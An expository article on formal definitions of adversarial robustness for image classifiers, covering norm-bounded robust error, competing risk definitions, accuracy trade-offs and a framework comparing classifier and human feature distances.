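# Formal definitions of adversarial robustness beyond norm balls

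## What does norm-bounded robustness promise, and what does it take for granted?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning classifier to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. More than a decade ago, researchers discovered that changes too faint for a person to notice can turn a neural network's correct answer into a wrong one, and nobody has yet removed this weakness. To state the problem mathematically, researchers chose a convenient definition of a "small" change as one whose length under some simple norm stays within a fixed limit. A classifier that gives the right answer under all such changes has norm-bounded robustness.

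A smaller group of researchers argues that distance under a norm is a poor substitute for what matters, which is usually whether a person would see two inputs as alike. They replace the norm with a reference, such as human judgments of similarity, and study how a classifier's own measure of distance relates to that reference. Their definitions build largely on the norm-bounded one, so this section begins there.

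A classifier is a function f that gives each input x a label from a fixed list. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the list has ten labels, including cat and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose x shows a cat and f(x) = cat. An attacker changes each number by about 0.03, carefully choosing whether to raise or lower it. The new image x′, called an adversarial example, still looks like the same cat, perhaps with a trace of grain, but f(x′) = truck.

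To call that answer wrong, we need an oracle, written h, that determines the true label of every input, including x′. The oracle is usually a person or a group of people, and the choice of oracle affects which answers count as errors. For the cat, any sensible oracle gives h(x′) = cat.

Ordinary networks have almost no defence against changes of the size just described. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, includes one conventionally trained network for comparison. That network labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, but 0% when an attacker can make such changes.

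### Norms, balls and robust error

Write δ = x′ − x for the change. Three measures of its size recur throughout the literature:

- ℓ0 is the number of coordinates that differ at all.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single difference, whatever happens elsewhere.

(Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling a change leaves the count where it was. The name has stuck anyway.)

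The relative size of two changes to an image can depend heavily on the norm. Turning one pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph from black to white has an ℓ2 length of 1.73, and shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 has nearly the same length, 1.74. Under ℓ∞ the single-pixel change is about 32 times larger than the other, and under ℓ0 it is about a thousand times smaller.

The norm ball around x with radius ε contains every input within that distance:

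B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

The radius limits how much the attacker can change the input. Computers store each colour value in an image as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts these values on a 0-to-1 scale. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every colour value by up to eight steps in either direction, or about 3% of the full range. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe this as the most common setting for CIFAR-10.

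Robust error is the probability that a labelled input (x, y), drawn from the data, has at least one point in its ball that the classifier gets wrong:

R(f, ε) = Pr[ there is an x′ in B(x, ε) with f(x′) ≠ y ]

Robust accuracy is one minus this number. At ε = 0 the formula gives the ordinary error rate, and the robust error never falls as ε grows. An input counts as an error if its ball contains even one misclassified point, however rare such points are, because the attacker chooses the point. If the classifier is right throughout the ball around a photograph, no attacker who stays inside that ball can change the answer, whatever the attacker knows about the network. This guarantee covers changes to one photograph at a time and doesn't extend outside the ball.

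Nobody can check the promise by brute force. Even counting only images that a computer can store, each colour value has up to 17 possible settings within the 8/255 budget, so the ball around one CIFAR-10 photograph can hold 17 to the power 3,072 images, a number about 3,780 digits long. Researchers therefore bound the true robust accuracy from above and below. To get an upper bound, they attack the model with strong search algorithms and count the photographs on which every search fails. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this is only an upper bound, since a better attack may exist that nobody has found. To get a lower bound, researchers prove mathematically that the ball contains no bad point. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the standard measure, certified accuracy, which is the share of images for which a verifier completes such a proof. It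 can never exceed the accuracy measured by attack.

For one small network on the RobustBench list, the verifier's lower bound on robust accuracy is 32.24% and the attackers' upper bound is 32.64%, so the true value is known to within half a percentage point. This certainty comes with a large loss of accuracy, since the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly.

### Why norms became the standard

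Part of the reason is that a norm is explicit. Two laboratories can specify the same test by agreeing on a dataset, a norm and a value of ε, without a panel of viewers or a model of human vision. Habit then reinforced the choice. RobustBench began with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 because, its maintainers explain, these were already the most studied settings.

Norm balls are also easy to search. Under ℓ∞ the ball is a box, so an attack can bring a point that falls outside it back in by clipping each coordinate separately. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic shortcut, which Goodfellow and colleagues devised in 2014. It approximates the classifier's loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) with a linear function near x. A linear function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, so the worst change under this approximation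 has a closed form, which moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Stronger attacks repeat smaller versions of this step and clip after each one.

The same geometry makes proofs possible. A linear classifier, for example, computes a score w·x + b and answers "cat" if the score is positive. Inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x, the score can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|. If the score at x exceeds that amount, the answer is "cat" everywhere in the ball. If all 3,072 weights have size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the score can change by up to 30.72 × 8/255, or about 0.96. A score of 0.5 can therefore be overturned, even though no single pixel could do it, because small changes to thousands of values add up. For deep networks, verifiers carry bounds of this kind from layer to layer, or replace the set of reachable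 values with a simpler shape that contains it. Dreossi and colleagues survey several such methods, all of which rely on the ball having a simple description.

### How well classifiers do

The dominant defence is adversarial training, which continually attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench lists with ordinary models. The table gives the top model on each list. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and ImageNet has a thousand classes and much larger photographs. The robustness figures come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

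| Benchmark and budget | Robust accuracy, top model | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

Two of these figures have already fallen, as one should expect of upper bounds. Attacks adapted to the particular model cut the 75.28% to 73.10%, so another model, at 73.71%, ranks first on CIFAR-10 by best known accuracy. RobustBench records a similar drop on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25%, which puts a different model first at 42.66%.

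Results outside the leaderboard are higher. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached robust accuracies of 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with the same perturbation budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports an ℓ∞ robust accuracy of 71.0% for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images.

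*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures, 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100. Its network uses no adversarial training. The network starts each run from a random internal state, so its answers vary, and the attack has to average over repeated draws. This test differs from the leaderboard's, so the figures are not directly comparable with those ranked there.

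By any of these measures, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers still fail on roughly one photograph in four at a perturbation limit of 8/255, including photographs they would misclassify without an attack. That is still an improvement on the best-known adversarially trained model of 2018, which has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the same list.

### From the ball to any set of allowed changes

Nothing in the formula for robust error needs a norm. Let S(x) be any set of inputs that an attacker may substitute for x:

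R(f, S) = Pr[ there is an x′ in S(x) with f(x′) ≠ y ]

S(x) might contain every rotation of the photograph by up to five degrees, or every version with a sticker in one corner. The norm ball is the special case S(x) = B(x, ε). Madry and colleagues' influential 2017 paper already defined adversarial training for a general set of allowed perturbations, with the ℓ∞ ball as the example.

Dreossi and colleagues built a template meant to fit most definitions in the literature. Given x, the attacker looks for an x* that belongs to a set of admissible inputs, keeps μ(x, x*) within a limit α, and changes the classifier's behaviour by at least a set amount β. Here μ is any function that gives a non-negative number for a pair of inputs. It can be a measure of risk or divergence, and need not be a norm or even a distance in the strict sense.

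The template covers many kinds of attack. It fits the original formulation of adversarial examples, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen wrong label. It also fits an attack meant to keep working when photographed from different angles, where μ is the average distance between the two images over a range of random transformations. In some of the work that Dreossi and colleagues survey, the attacker moves objects in a scene description, which a renderer turns into an image, rather than editing pixels directly.

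This freedom allows sets that have no formula, such as "all images a person would take for the same photograph", which we cannot clip to or propagate through the layers of a network. The template also has no separate place for the true label of x*. Its third constraint describes only what the classifier does, so whether that behavior is correct depends on the first two constraints, and therefore on whoever chose the admissible set and μ.

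### Two assumptions behind the ball

The formula for robust error uses y, the label of the original x, as the correct answer for every x′ in the norm ball. It therefore assumes that every point in the ball has the same true label as x, so that h(x′) = h(x). Treating robust accuracy as safety from changes that people miss requires a second assumption, that the ball contains every such change.

Norm-bounded robustness assumes that every image in the ball has the same correct label and that the ball contains the changes people would overlook, but either assumption can fail. Suppose a photograph shows a ship in fog, and the hull differs from the grey behind it by less than 8/255 in every colour value. The ball of radius 8/255 around that photograph then contains an image of plain fog, and a classifier must still answer "ship" for that image to count as robust. The second assumption fails when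 an ordinary photograph is brightened evenly by 9/255. Few people would notice, but the result lies outside the ball, so a perfect score at 8/255 guarantees nothing about it. Shifting the photograph sideways by one pixel can move it much further outside the ball, because some colour value changes by the full range from 0 to 1 wherever black meets white.

The first assumption requires ε to be smaller than the shortest change that alters a true label, and the second requires it to be at least as large as the longest change that a person would overlook. One radius can satisfy both only if every overlooked change, on every image, is shorter than every label-altering one.

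Large radii can make robustness impossible. If two images with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, the midpoint between them is in both balls, and no classifier can assign it both labels. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of one half, a uniform mid-grey image is in every ball, so a classifier can be robust on all its inputs only if they all have the same label.

Some authors write the first assumption into the definition as a condition. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial*, robustness work, require that an attack have small norm and also that it not mislead a human; a change that does mislead one they class as image counterfeiting. They then measure a classifier's exposure at a correctly labelled x by the volume of the ball that holds genuine attacks:

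V(x) = volume of { z in B(x, r) : f(z) ≠ h(z) and h(z) = f(x) }

This measure avoids the problem of the foggy ship by excluding points where h changes its answer. In place of the first assumption, it requires a function h that gives the one human answer for every image in the ball, including images no human has ever seen. The second assumption remains, since V(x) still extends only to radius r. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, that robustness inside the ball does not align a classifier's categories with people's.

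### Distances that ignore some differences

If pixel norms measure the wrong thing, the natural fix is to measure distance using only the features that matter. This requires a slightly looser definition of distance.

A metric d assigns a non-negative number to each pair of points and follows three rules. It is symmetric, so d(x, x′) = d(x′, x). It obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. It is zero only between identical points. Every norm defines a metric, ‖x − x′‖, and so does counting the coordinates that differ, as ℓ0 does. A pseudometric keeps the first two rules, and each point is still at distance zero from itself, but two different points may also be at distance zero.

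Pseudometrics arise whenever something discards information before comparing. A feature map g is the part of a classifier or an oracle that turns an input into the features on which it decides. In a neural network, g might be every layer except the last, and the last layer then picks a label from the features. Given a metric d on the features, define a distance on the inputs:

d_g(x, x′) = d(g(x), g(x′))

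Symmetry and the triangle inequality carry over because d satisfies them at any points g produces. The last rule, that only identical inputs have distance zero, carries over only if g never maps two different inputs to the same features.

For example, let g replace the three colour values of each pixel with their average, so that 3,072 numbers become 1,024 shades of grey. A pure red square and a pure green one then have the same features, so d_g between them is zero, although they are far apart in pixel space. The set of images within a small d_g of the red square is very different from a norm ball, since it includes drastic changes of hue but excludes modest changes of brightness.

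Collisions of this kind are unavoidable in most networks. A network that reduces 3,072 values to a few hundred features is a continuous map into a lower-dimensional space, and no such map can keep all its inputs distinct. Whenever d_g(x, x′) = 0 for the classifier's own feature map, the classifier gives x and x′ the same label, whether or not that is correct, because the label depends only on the features. People discard information too, but there is no reason to expect them to discard the same information.

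### Coarser and finer topologies

To compare two such distances without fixing a radius, some of the definitions turn to topology. Under a metric or pseudometric d, a set is open if every point in it has some room to move: around each point there is a positive radius within which everything still belongs to the set. The topology of d is the collection of all its open sets. One topology is coarser than another, and the other finer, if every set open in the first is also open in the second. (By this convention, a topology counts as both coarser and finer than itself.)

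An equivalent statement in terms of distances is easier to use. The topology of d₁ is coarser than that of d₂ exactly when, for every point x and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that

d₂(x, x′) < δ implies d₁(x, x′) < ε

In words, moving close enough to x under d₂ guarantees closeness under d₁, however strict the demand.

For inputs with two coordinates, (a, b), the distance d₁ = |a − a′| ignores the second coordinate, while the ℓ∞ distance d₂ is the larger of |a − a′| and |b − b′|. Any two points within ε of each other under d₂ are also within ε under d₁. But (0, 0) and (0, 5) are at distance 0 under d₁ and 5 under d₂, so no bound on d₁, however small, guarantees a d₂ distance below 1. The topology of d₁ is therefore strictly coarser than that of d₂. Its open sets are made of full vertical strips, because an open set that contains a point must also contain everything directly above and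 below it.

The same test can be used to compare the three pixel measures. On images with n values, the ℓ2 length of a change is at least its ℓ∞ size and at most √n times that size, so closeness in either measure guarantees closeness in the other, and the two topologies coincide. The ℓ0 topology is strictly finer than both, because an ℓ0 distance below 1 means that no coordinate differs, which makes every single image an open set.

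The condition requires only that some δ exist. It sets no lower bound on δ, which may be smaller at some points x than at others. Multiplying d₁ by a thousand leaves its topology unchanged, but a budget that used to allow a given change may then exclude it. For CIFAR-10 photographs, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ have the same topology, but their values for a single change can differ by a factor of about 55.

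## When an input is altered, whose label decides what counts as an error?

Robust error judges the answer at x′ by the label of the original x, which is why a classifier had to call plain fog a ship in order to count as robust. Some researchers compare f(x′) with something else, and the same classifier can then look fragile or flawless. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three definitions. Under each of them the attacker succeeds at x if the ball B(x, ε) contains an x′ that meets a condition:

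- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the classifier changes its answer.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ h(x), so the answer at x′ differs from the true label of the original.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ h(x′), so the answer is wrong for x′ itself.

The risk is the probability that the attacker succeeds on a random input. The robust error in the previous section is a corrupted-instance risk, and so is every RobustBench figure. Theorists still use this version, for instance in *Concave Certificates* (2026). *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball" and the error-region version "exact in the ball".

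Diochnos and colleagues give two conditions under which the definitions agree. The first, truth proximity, is also the first of the two assumptions behind the norm ball, that the true label never changes inside it. Under this condition, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are equivalent. If initial correctness, f(x) = h(x), also holds, the prediction-change definition is equivalent to them too. Both conditions are reasonable for a clear photograph, a tiny budget and a classifier that labels the photograph correctly, but neither holds in general.

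Defining an error as a change in prediction ignores the true label. A network that answers "truck" for every CIFAR-10 photograph never changes its answer, so its risk is zero at any budget, though it is right only 10% of the time. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) raise this objection in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. Real models show a milder form of the problem. Merkli, Bielik and colleagues report in *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy* that robustly trained networks are often both robust and inaccurate on many samples, which gives a false sense of safety.

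The corrupted-instance definition is practical because it needs only the labels that come with the dataset, but even the true function can have high risk under it. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity, where the inputs are strings of bits and the true label says whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so a classifier that computes parity perfectly has a corrupted-instance risk of 100% at a budget of one bit. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that as the budget grows to cover the whole input space, the classifier with the lowest corrupted-instance risk becomes a constant function. Under the error-region definition, the true function is the best classifier at every budget.

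The error-region definition requires knowing h(x′) for inputs that nobody has labelled and that may never occur naturally. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the first two bits of every string in the data are equal, and the true label is a copy of either the first bit or the second. A learner cannot tell which from any amount of data. Flipping one of the two bits makes the two rules give different labels, so any classifier has an error-region risk of at least 50% under one of them, even if its ordinary error is zero under both.

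### A worked example

Let x be a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The true label is "positive" above 0 and "negative" otherwise. The classifier switches at 0.1 instead, so it is wrong between 0 and 0.1, which is 5% of inputs. The attacker can move x by up to 0.3.

Under the prediction-change definition, the attacker succeeds wherever x is within 0.3 of the classifier's boundary. This interval runs from −0.2 to 0.4, a length of 0.6 out of 2, or 30% of inputs. The corrupted-instance definition gives the same interval. The attacker succeeds on a truly positive x if it can lower x to 0.1, which covers 0 to 0.4, and on a truly negative x if it can raise x above 0.1, which covers −0.2 to 0. Under the error-region definition, the attacker needs x to end up between 0 and 0.1, which is possible from anywhere between −0.3 and 0.4, or 35% of inputs.

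A fourth count includes only changes that do not change the true label. The attacker still has to move the input to between 0 and 0.1, where the true label is positive, but now also has to start from a positive number. Only starting points from 0 to 0.4 qualify, or 20%.

| What counts as an error at x′ | Boundary at 0.1, budget 0.3 | Boundary at 0.1, budget 0.05 | Perfect classifier, budget 0.3 |
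|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Corrupted instance | 30% | 7.5% | 30% |
| Error region | 35% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong answer, true label unchanged | 20% | 7.5% | 0% |

The column for the smaller budget shows that prediction change and corrupted instance match at 0.3 only by coincidence. In the last column, the perfect classifier scores 30% because it labels altered inputs correctly. If the attacker moves 0.2 to −0.1, the correct label changes and so does the classifier's prediction, but prediction change and corrupted instance both count this as an error.

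The difference between 35% and 20% comes from inputs between −0.3 and 0. The attacker moves these across the true boundary into the region the classifier still labels "negative". The true label changes but the classifier's output does not, so x′ is an invariance adversarial example.

### How far apart the definitions can be

Diochnos and colleagues measured the disagreement on a standard learning problem. The inputs are strings of 100 random bits, and the true label is "yes" if every bit in a certain set is 1. The learning algorithm, FIND-S, starts from the rule that all 100 bits must be 1, and drops a bit from the rule whenever a "yes" example has a 0 there. If the true rule involves 20 bits, about one random string in a million is a "yes". A training set of 7,232 strings almost never contains one, so the algorithm keeps its starting rule and answers "no" to almost every string.

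Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to succeed against this classifier, because every 0 in the string has to become a 1. Under the error-region definition, the average is about 10. The attacker only has to make sure the 20 bits that matter are all 1, at which point the correct answer becomes "yes" but the classifier still outputs "no". By the first two definitions the classifier is very robust, mostly because its output barely depends on its input.

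The paper's main theorem applies to any classifier and any true labelling when the inputs are uniformly random n-bit strings. If the classifier errs on 1% of strings and n is large, an attacker who can flip about 1.17√n bits raises the error-region risk to at least 50%, and flipping up to 2.34√n bits raises it to 99%. For strings of 10,000 bits, these limits are 117 and 234 bits.

The proof bounds how fast the set of misclassified strings grows when every string within r flips is added to it. By an isoperimetric inequality from the 1960s, the slowest-growing sets are balls, such as all strings with at most k ones. The number of ones in a random 10,000-bit string has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50. The ball that holds 1% of these strings stops about 2.33 standard deviations, or 116 ones, below the mean, so adding every string within about 116 flips expands it to half of all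 strings. Any other error set that holds 1% of strings grows to at least half within about the same number of flips.

Diochnos and colleagues state that their bounds do not cover the distributions that generate images. The same geometry also applies to the true labels. If there are two true labels and each covers at least 1% of strings, 234 flips are enough to reach a string with the other true label from at least 98% of starting points. At that budget, a perfect classifier has a prediction-change risk of at least 98% and an error-region risk of zero, whereas a classifier with 1% ordinary error has an error-region risk of at least 99%. The theorem therefore covers attackers who can change the correct label, and many of the errors it guarantees may involve such a change.

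### Whether the risk is a number at all

The proof treats error-region risk as the probability of an expanded set, which contains every point within ε of a mistake. Corrupted-instance risk has a similar form. Every set of bit strings has a probability, but in continuous spaces only measurable sets do. These are usually taken to be the Borel sets, which are built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Pydi and Jog (2022) show in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that a classifier's decision region can be Borel while its expansion is not, which leaves the formula for the risk undefined.

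An earlier fix adds every point whose distance from the set is at most ε, where distance means the greatest lower bound of the distances to its members. This always yields a measurable set, but it can include points that the attacker would have to move more than ε to reach the original set. If the set is all numbers strictly between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.3, the fix adds −0.3, which is more than 0.3 away from every number in the set. Pydi and Jog instead enlarge the family of measurable sets just enough to include every expansion of a Borel set. In Euclidean space, they prove the stronger result that expanding any Lebesgue-measurable set (one with a well-defined volume) gives another, because the points at distance exactly ε from the set have zero volume.

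They also prove that, under stated conditions, several ways of modelling the attacker give the same risk. The attacker may pick the worst point in each ball, follow a fixed rule for moving inputs, or shift the whole distribution without moving any part of it further than ε. They study the corrupted-instance family, but their result about expansions holds for any Borel set, including an error region.

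These measurability problems do not affect leaderboard results. A two-class network with a continuous score has open or closed decision regions, and the problems do not arise for such regions. In theoretical work, however, Pydi and Jog say that neglecting measurability led to incorrect proofs.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

On all four RobustBench lists, the top adversarially trained model is less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model. Several theoretical papers argued that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, and the choice of definition can produce such a loss.

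The worked example shows this if negative numbers are made twice as common as positive ones, with each group still spread evenly. A classifier with its boundary at 0 then makes no ordinary errors and has a corrupted-instance risk of 30%. If the boundary moves to 0.3, the attacker can no longer push any negative number across it. Positive numbers up to 0.6, which are 20% of all inputs, are either already on the wrong side or can be pushed there. Corrupted-instance risk therefore falls from 30% to 20%, even though ordinary error rises from 0% to 10%, so training against this risk favors the wrong boundary. The same move raises error-region risk from 0% to 40%.

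Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, blame the definition for the apparent conflict and revise it. They introduce a base classifier b, which in vision tasks is a person. An altered input x′ in the ball is adversarial only if

f(x) = b(x), b(x′) = b(x) and f(x′) ≠ b(x)

In words, the classifier's answer matches the person's on the original input, the person's answer stays the same after the input is altered, and the classifier's answer changes. This is the usual idea of a sensitivity adversarial example. Stalder and colleagues' volume measure uses the same three conditions with h in place of b.

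The 20% in the worked example does not exactly match this definition, because Suggala and colleagues define adversarial risk as only the extra error that the attacker causes. Numbers between 0 and 0.1 drop out because the classifier gets them wrong even without an attack. That leaves the interval from 0.1 to 0.4, or 15%. Adding back the ordinary error of 5% gives 20%.

Their central theorem concerns a classifier f that minimises R(f) + λR_adv(f), where R is ordinary error, R_adv is the revised adversarial risk, and λ ≥ 0 weights the second term. A Bayes-optimal classifier gives every input its most probable label, so no classifier has lower ordinary error. If the base classifier is Bayes optimal and f may be any measurable function, then every minimiser is Bayes optimal, whatever the value of λ.

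The base classifier b has the lowest possible R by assumption. Its own R_adv is zero, because the definition admits only changes that leave its answer alone, and R_adv can never be negative. So b minimises both terms, and any other minimiser has to match its ordinary error. The trade-off disappears because the same classifier is now the standard for both accuracy and robustness. This setup is sensible, but the result follows more from the definition than from anything discovered about networks.

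The theorem needs each of its assumptions. Suppose biopsies supply the labels for a set of medical scans, and the base classifier is a radiologist who sometimes misreads the scans. The first term then pulls f towards the biopsies and the second towards the radiologist, so the trade-off returns, and λ determines which has more influence. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge this case.

It is a larger assumption that the learner can choose any function and has unlimited data. Suggala and colleagues show what can go wrong without it, using data with d coordinates, of which only k carry information about the label. Their linear classifier gives every irrelevant coordinate a weight of 1/√(d − k). Its ordinary error is within two percentage points of the best possible, but an ℓ∞ attacker who pushes all the irrelevant coordinates slightly in the harmful direction succeeds on at least 95% of inputs,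 and the budget required shrinks as d grows. If the irrelevant coordinates are always zero in the data, ordinary training can end at a Bayes-optimal classifier with this flaw, because nothing penalises the weights on those coordinates. Accuracy and robustness are compatible in these cases, but a learner who aims only for accuracy may not achieve robustness, so Suggala and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is still necessary.

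They also give a margin condition under which minimising the older risk still yields Bayes-optimal classifiers. The condition is that, with probability one, the Bayes-optimal label stays the same throughout the ball around a random input. If no Bayes-optimal rule satisfies it, then for every large enough λ the minimisers are not Bayes optimal. They tested this on artificial data consisting of two squares separated by a gap of 2, with labels noisy enough that the best possible error is 30%. The trained classifier's ordinary error stayed at 30% for budgets up to 1, half the gap, and could rise for larger budgets.

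There is less evidence for photographs. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies suggesting that CIFAR-10 violates the margin condition at ℓ∞ budgets above 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, but they leave open whether the condition holds at the budgets people use. Their theorems therefore do not show that the definition causes the accuracy gap on RobustBench. Limited data or limited networks could be enough to produce the gap.

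The revision by Suggala and colleagues also misses every case in which the classifier should have changed its answer but did not, because it excludes any change that alters the person's label. For example, one FIND-S classifier labels practically every input "no". It answers "yes" only for the string of all ones, where "yes" is correct, so an attacker can never cause a wrong "yes". Its revised adversarial risk is practically zero at any budget, although ten well-chosen flips are enough, on average, to make its answer wrong.

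### Letting the target move with the input

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) allows for ambiguous inputs by treating the truth as a set of probabilities, so an image might be 70% cat and 30% dog. Standard adversarial training pushes the classifier's probabilities at the altered input x′ towards the true probabilities at the original input x, which ignores real changes between the two. The paper's alternative, self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the classifier at x′ with the truth at x′. SCORE resembles error-region risk but uses probabilities instead of single labels, and it is minimised when the classifier outputs the true probabilities.

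The true probabilities at x′ are unknown, so nobody can train on SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues get around this by measuring the gap between two sets of probabilities with a metric D. Let C be the average, over inputs, of the largest D between the truth at x and the truth anywhere in its ball. The triangle inequality then gives

|R_old − C| ≤ R_SCORE ≤ R_old + C

where R_old is the usual robust error measured with D. Reducing R_old lowers the upper bound on SCORE, but only usefully down to a point. Once R_old falls below C, the lower bound starts to rise. In a toy problem with C at about 0.12, SCORE fell for roughly the first hundred training steps and then climbed while R_old went on falling. The analysis led them to train with squared error in place of the usual KL divergence, and this improved leading methods on RobustBench. Those scores are still corrupted-instance scores, so they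 show that the training method is useful and leave the proposed definition untested.

A single budget for all inputs causes a related problem, because classes can lie close together in one region and far apart in another. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) illustrates this with four points in the plane. On the left, (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1) have different labels, and on the right so do (1, 0.9) and (1, 2). The left pair limits any shared budget to 0.1. A flat boundary at height 1 satisfies that budget at all four points, but it lies only 0.1 from (1, 0.9), even though a boundary on the right could stay more than 0.5 from both points there.

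Their adaptive robust loss gives each input x its own radius, that of the largest ball around x in which a chosen Bayes-optimal classifier gives a single label. A classifier incurs no loss at x if it labels x correctly and gives the same label throughout that ball. The chosen Bayes-optimal classifier's adaptive robust loss equals its ordinary error, so it is again optimal for both accuracy and robustness.

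The test is strict for every other classifier. In the worked example, with all numbers equally likely, the ball around any positive x reaches down to 0 and includes numbers that the classifier gets wrong. Every positive input therefore fails, and the loss is 50%, as it would be even if the classifier's boundary were at 0.001. Chowdhury and Urner's practical version is less strict. Because the Bayes-optimal classifier is unknown, it sets the radius for each training example to a fraction of the distance to the nearest example with a different label. With a fraction of one half and plenty of data, only numbers between 0 and 0.2 fail, for a loss of 10%.

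All these revisions change the label that f(x′) is compared with, or the radius of the ball, but they still define the ball with a norm. Wang, Gao and Qi's strong-robustness still requires the oracle to give both inputs the same label, but it also lets the oracle decide which inputs are close.

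## How can a classifier's sense of distance be compared with a person's?

A network and a person can assign the same labels to a test set of photographs and still differ in which photographs they treat as similar. To compare the two, *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) describes both as turning the input into features and then applying a simple rule to those features. Its main claim is that a classifier's robustness depends on how its features relate to the person's.

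### Two feature maps, two distances

We can write the classifier as f = c₁ ∘ g₁, where the feature map g₁ acts first and the decision rule c₁ picks a label from its output. In a deep network, c₁ is the last layer. The oracle has the same structure, h = c₂ ∘ g₂. When a person reads a handwritten digit, for instance, g₂ might keep the shape of the stroke and drop the background pixels.

The classifier compares features with a metric d₁, and the oracle with a metric d₂. Each metric gives a distance between inputs:

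D₁(x, x′) = d₁(g₁(x), g₁(x′))

D₂(x, x′) = d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′))

The classifier's distance and the person's distance are both pseudometrics on the same images, so we can compare them directly even if the two sets of features have different numbers of dimensions.

Wang and colleagues define an oracle as a process that generates the true labels for a particular task, and they assume it makes no random errors. D₂ therefore depends on the task as well as the person. For example, a person can ignore the length of a cat's fur when sorting cats from dogs, but not when naming breeds.

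An input x′ is an adversarial example for x if

f(x) ≠ f(x′), D₂(x, x′) < δ₂ and h(x) = h(x′)

The limit δ₂ plays the role of ε in a norm ball, but it limits the oracle's distance. The definition that Suggala and colleagues later proposed also requires the oracle's label to stay the same, but it keeps the norm ball and requires the classifier to be right about x. The δ₂ definition does not require the classifier to be right about x. For example, if an attacker moves 0.05 to 0.15 against the earlier classifier, which switches at 0.1 when the true boundary is at 0, the classifier's answer goes from wrong to right, and the pair still counts. The definition guarantees only that one of the two answers is wrong, since the answers differ and the true label stays the same.

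### Strong-robustness

A classifier is {δ₂, η}-strong-robust if

Pr[ f(x) = f(x′) | h(x) = h(x′) and D₂(x, x′) < δ₂ ] > 1 − η

The classifier must give the same label to any two inputs that the oracle labels alike and that lie within δ₂ of each other by the oracle's measure of distance. Exceptions are allowed as long as they make up a share of these pairs smaller than η. Robust error, by contrast, allows no exceptions within a ball.

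The condition does not require f(x) to be correct, so a classifier can satisfy it while being wrong about both inputs. It also excludes every pair with different true labels, so invariance adversarial examples do not affect the result.

Wang and colleagues add that most earlier work assumes the oracle always gives close inputs the same label. If so, the requirement h(x) = h(x′) is redundant. This assumption is the truth-proximity condition from the previous section, with the oracle's distance in place of a norm.

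### What has to match

Suppose x and x′ are close by the oracle's measure of distance. If this guarantees that they are also close by the classifier's measure, and the classifier always gives the same label to inputs that are close by its own measure, then it gives x and x′ the same label. The framework's theorems all build on this reasoning.

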